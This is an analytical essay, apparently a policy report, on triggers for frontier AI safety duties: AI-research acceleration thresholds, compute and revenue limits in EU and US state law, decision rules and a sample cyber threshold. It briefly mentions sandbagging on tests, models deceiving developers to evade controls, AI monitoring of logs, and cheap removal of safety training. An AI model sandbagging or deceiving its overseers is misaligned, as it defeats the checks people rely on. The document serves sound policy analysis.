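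Zinner defends the use of expectations because, by the time benchmark scores reveal a faster trend, the research that produced it is already finished. But the policy doesn't specify how soon the doubling must come or how likely it must be. A company could declare the threshold met whether it expected the doubling next month or in ten years. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models it is counting on, and it gives no date or size for the expected speed-up. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, so outsiders can't judge whether the declaration was early, late or about right.

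The declaration also fits awkwardly with the duties in Anthropic's policy. For example, the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. If Anthropic's progress has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it isn't clear which model would trigger the review. Anthropic's planned response includes ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

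Some observers had already concluded that Anthropic had passed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, argued this on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Mowshowitz found METR's results unsurprising and wanted Congress to see the full evidence. Brinsa was more concerned that the public had received a verdict it couldn't check, and the filing on 10 November did little to change that.

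### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that has to more than double to double the total. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

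Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and uses a simple economic model called a Cobb-Douglas function. With each quantity measured relative to its old level, one can write it as

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months they would need a tenfold increase in labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside the company.

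The estimate depends heavily on its starting point. The table below applies the model to several figures from METR's assessment. It assumes that compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, and that AI causes all of the acceleration. It leaves out the extra help needed as ideas become harder to find.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed |
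|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as much |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as much |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore becomes 2.6 to 25. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, which is why the square root gives each an exponent of 0.5. If labour's exponent were 0.7, tripling algorithmic progress would take about 4.8 times as much labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take about 39 times as much.

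Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. This is only weak support, because METR thought Anthropic's earlier staff survey could show little. The tenfold estimate is less certain than the general point that doubling progress through labour alone requires much more than twice the labour, unless experiments hardly matter or the company has also gained a lot of computing power.

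Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The models did poorly on tasks that require judgement, which is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, though they were improving on those tasks too.

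### OpenAI's fivefold threshold and Google DeepMind's steady index

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI sustain, for several months, a pace of producing new model generations in one-fifth of the time they took in 2024.

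A company whose progress had doubled could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold while staying far below OpenAI's fivefold mark. A fixed 2024 baseline is easier to check than an estimate of progress without AI, but it doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff or computers. The fivefold mark would also trigger late, since OpenAI would have to work at that pace for months before reaching it. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, one level below its Critical rating for cybersecurity.

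OpenAI has published more direct evidence about its own organisation than about its overall pace. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from an estimated 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

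The overall figure depends on what staff ask the agents to do. If these were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 39% to 70% would raise the average from 46% to 63% without any improvement in the agents. The average could also fall as the agents improved, if researchers began to trust them with harder work. OpenAI's results are good evidence that its agents do substantial real research work, but they don't show how much faster the company produces better models.

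Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall pace of progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from October 2026, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

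On 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had given a different emphasis, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing a change since October, or using the term loosely for any help AI gives in building its successors. AI could also contribute a great deal while the overall pace stays the same, because other sources of progress have slowed. In that case, Google DeepMind could have met the doubling test in Anthropic's version 3.1 without meeting the one in version 3.4.

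## Choosing triggers: proxies, safety margins and the cost of errors

Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met because of what it expected from future models, while OpenAI's fivefold threshold requires several months of observed progress. Anthropic could therefore act long before OpenAI on much the same danger. Earlier triggers usually rely on evidence that is less closely tied to harm.

### Six kinds of trigger

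| Trigger | How early it comes | How easily people can check or game it | Environments it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Hardware records reveal it, but a developer can stay under a limit by training more efficiently | None in particular |
| Breadth of tasks | Once testers can try the model | The result depends on who lists and counts the tasks | The listed tasks, usually ordinary useful ones |
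| Test scores | During or after training | Outsiders with access can repeat a test, but weak elicitation or sandbagging lowers the score | The test's tasks, harness and targets |
| Forecasts | Months or more ahead | Nobody can check a forecast until its date, and the forecaster chooses which trend to extend | Those behind the measure being forecast |
| Use and access | When a model gets new users or permissions | Company logs show it, but a developer can read "extensive access" narrowly | The real setting |
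| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | The evidence is strong if someone notices the incident and reports it | The setting of the last failure, which may differ from the next |

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose rating a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then applying the strictest resulting rating. A moderately capable system that could acquire resources or create further agents might therefore face the tightest controls. Because the ratings aren't averaged, a low capability score can't cancel out dangerous permissions. But access triggers largely stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer see who is using the copies or what tools they have added.

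### "Significant generality" in EU law

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify how many tasks or how different they must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible, so a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

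The definition of a general-purpose model takes precedence when it conflicts with the compute threshold. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold but is too narrow to count as general-purpose. An unusually versatile model can qualify with fewer than 10^23. The European Commission therefore has to judge how broad a model's abilities are in hard cases. It accepts that compute is an "imperfect proxy" and may take benchmarks into account later.

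The EU imposes stricter duties, including risk assessment and protection against theft, on models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This presumption places the model in the systemic-risk group. The Commission can change the threshold and can also add models below it to the group.

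High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the bar rises as the leading models improve. This keeps the rules focused on the frontier, but it works poorly for dangers that stay the same as models improve. A model released in 2028 could have every dangerous ability of a 2026 model, and its developer could still argue that it wasn't among the most advanced.

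The procedure is better designed. A developer has to estimate its compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It can argue that the model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason to exempt a model from classification.

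Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But just before those powers took effect, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can check many compute estimates but would struggle to repeat even one trial like the eight-week laboratory study of novices.

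### Compute and revenue in three American states

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also combines a test of generality with a compute threshold. The law defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework.

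The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and numbers. Illinois follows them closely in SB 315, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. A federal executive order on frontier models sets no compute figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

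In California and New York, compute and revenue tests determine which companies must write a framework, and each company chooses its own capability thresholds. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines make a company's commitments more binding, but they also create more legal risk for a company that writes precise thresholds than for one that writes vague ones.

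Both laws set a scale of harm and part of a baseline. They define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both exclude risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

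Critical safety incidents also trigger reporting duties. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. The deadline in Illinois is also 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

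California and New York define a critical incident narrowly. Three of the definition's four parts require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, so it would probably have had to qualify under the fourth part, and lawyers could argue about whether it did. A trigger meant to give warning should also cover serious near misses.

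### Where countable proxies miss

SB 53 is unusually explicit about the reasons for using numerical thresholds. Each year, a state agency must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, and revenue is often easy to verify from company accounts, but neither measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

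Better training methods weaken a fixed compute limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below even the EU's limit. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly improve through techniques applied after initial training, such as letting them use more computing power to produce an answer. That computing power doesn't count as training compute.

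A smaller model can also learn from a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The amended law has no such clause. The original also used a threshold of $100 million in total compute costs to identify large developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance, but under a revenue threshold, a well-funded start-up with few sales could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

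Compute thresholds can also miss modifications that make a model much more dangerous, such as removing its refusals. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. But Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, which buys far less compute than that limit.

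The generality requirement also excludes dangerous specialized models. A model that could only design pathogens wouldn't be a foundation model under SB 53, however much compute its training took. The compute thresholds will also cover more and more models behind the frontier. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

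These faults matter less if the 10^26 threshold only determines who has to run tests. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then only has to run some tests, and regulators can use other triggers for small or specialised models. The faults would be much more serious if staying below the threshold exempted a model from every safety duty.

### How sure a developer needs to be

Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a policy also has to specify how likely a crossing must be before the developer acts. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the model hasn't crossed, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Waiting is a mistake only if the model has crossed, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when

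pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

This rule can justify acting even after a reassuring test result. Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the capability threshold. A good test flags 80% of models that have crossed it and 20% of those that haven't. If the test doesn't flag this model, the chance falls to about 3%, and the developer can wait. But if poor elicitation means the test flags only 50% of models that have crossed, the same result leaves a 6.5% chance, and the developer should act.

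The factor of 20 is a judgement, and it should change with the response. Another round of testing is cheap, so a miss might be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 0.1% chance would justify the testing. Halting all development is so expensive that the factor might be only three, and the halt would then require a 25% chance. The factor also depends on how well the response works. If safeguards would prevent only half the harm counted in M, a factor of 20 becomes ten, and the required chance rises to about 9%.

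Developers and the public may disagree about the factor because errors harm them differently. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm from a miss would reduce the factor from 20 to two and wait until the chance reached 33%. False alarms also hurt outsiders, including biologists who lose access to a useful model and software maintainers who can't get help fixing a flaw. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can lock in ineffective measures if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

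### How early to raise the alarm

A developer also needs enough time to prepare. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, a purely illustrative figure. If METR's recent trend continues, with a doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, public models will reach it in

3.6 × log₂(40/27) ≈ 2 months

If a developer tested every three months, the horizon could rise from 27 to 48 hours between tests, and the developer would miss the point at which it crossed 40 hours. Even at METR's slower long-run rate, the rise from 27 to 40 hours would take less than four months. California and New York require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months by default, but to review their frameworks only once a year.

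The alarm therefore has to allow for both the gap between tests and the time needed to build safeguards. If these are T and B months, the developer should raise the alarm at

40 / 2^((T + B)/3.6) hours

| Gap between tests | Time to build safeguards | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 27 hours |
| 1 month | 4 months | 15 hours |
| 3 months | 4 months | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 11 months | 3 hours |

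The best public models have already reached all four levels. The range of building times is realistic. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient 25 days after its first warning about Astra, though it already had many controls in place. Anthropic took 11 months to extend its biology classifiers to contractors' traffic. A developer that builds safeguards before it needs them can wait much longer before issuing a warning.

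The trigger needs a further margin for measurement error. If METR's human timings were off by the factor of 2.3 discussed earlier, a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon of 62 hours and would already have crossed the threshold.

### Risk thresholds and safety cases

A policy can also set a limit on harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold by how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries, companies must reduce risks between two such limits until further reductions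 would cost grossly more than they are worth.

Risk estimates for AI are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. Compute would serve as a first filter.

In the earlier example, someone attempts a catastrophic attack once every ten years, with a 0.1% chance of success. If a regulator allowed AI to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of such an attack succeeding, a model could raise the chance of success per attempt to at most 0.2%. If someone attempted the attack only once a century, the limit would be 1.1%. A model that raised the chance to 1% would exceed the first limit but not the second.

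That sensitivity is a serious weakness, but setting a capability threshold without considering the number of attempts would only hide the same guess. A risk threshold also lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, and it stops a company from waiting to see an estimate before deciding how much risk is acceptable. The company can still produce a low estimate, though, and Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds strengthen the incentive to do so. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. Developers have made little progress on setting their own. All twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept.

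*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the estimates with Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of related events. Analysts can combine test results with evidence about attackers and defences, then update the estimate when any of it changes. This makes the guesswork easier to inspect, but it doesn't supply missing data.

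A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It can rest on the model's lack of dangerous abilities, on safeguards that would stop them causing harm, or on evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Once a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, its safety case must rest on one of the other two arguments.

Safety cases suit unfamiliar systems because they can use whatever evidence is available, but the same flexibility helps a company argue for the answer it wants. They work best alongside thresholds. Crossing a threshold can require the developer to present a new safety case, and an outside reviewer can then judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

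### A sample specification

A threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same finding, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Jackson and colleagues quote a cyber threshold from Magic that comes fairly close. It describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. But it requires only a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, a phrase that evaluators could interpret very differently.

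The specification below returns to the hospital example. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Harm | A criminal steals patient records from a hospital or locks staff out of them |
| Environments | 100 simulated hospital networks that an independent organisation designs from a survey of real hospitals and keeps secret. The number of each kind reflects the expected harm from attacks on it. Some run outdated software, and some have a security team on duty |
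| Actor and resources | One person with no hacking experience, with $5,000 and 14 days for each network. The model runs without safeguards, in the best harness the testers can find, and can use copies of itself |
| Baseline | Similar people with a search engine but no AI, who fail on almost every network |
| Early alert | Success on two networks, or a forecast of success on five within six months. The developer informs the regulator within two weeks, starts building safeguards and tests monthly |
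| Main threshold | A true success rate of 10% across networks of these kinds |
| Main trigger | Success on five networks. The developer can then release the model or use it widely in-house only if expert attackers, working against its safeguards, succeed on no more than one network |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or 30 days after a serious incident if that comes sooner. If nobody completes the review, two successes become the main trigger |
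| Who can contest the finding | A public AI security institute with access to the unprotected model and the test records. It can order a repeat test, and any safeguards stay on until the regulator decides |

The main trigger is five successes rather than ten because 100 networks are a small sample. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, four successes would leave about a 2% chance that the true rate was 10% or more. Five would leave about 5.4%, just over the decision rule's 5% threshold. This calculation treats the networks as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if they share a designer's habits.

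Such caution would cause false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 4% would set off the main trigger 37% of the time. Using more networks would reduce these false alarms, but a full round of tests could already cost $500,000 in attack budgets alone. The developer should therefore also be able to ask for a repeat test.

The public institute's power to challenge the finding itself matters because an audit might leave the finding unexamined. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the new Illinois requirement as a compliance audit. An auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its framework without checking whether the simulated networks resembled real hospitals. The institute could check, and might find, for example, that none of the networks included employees whom a model could trick over the phone.
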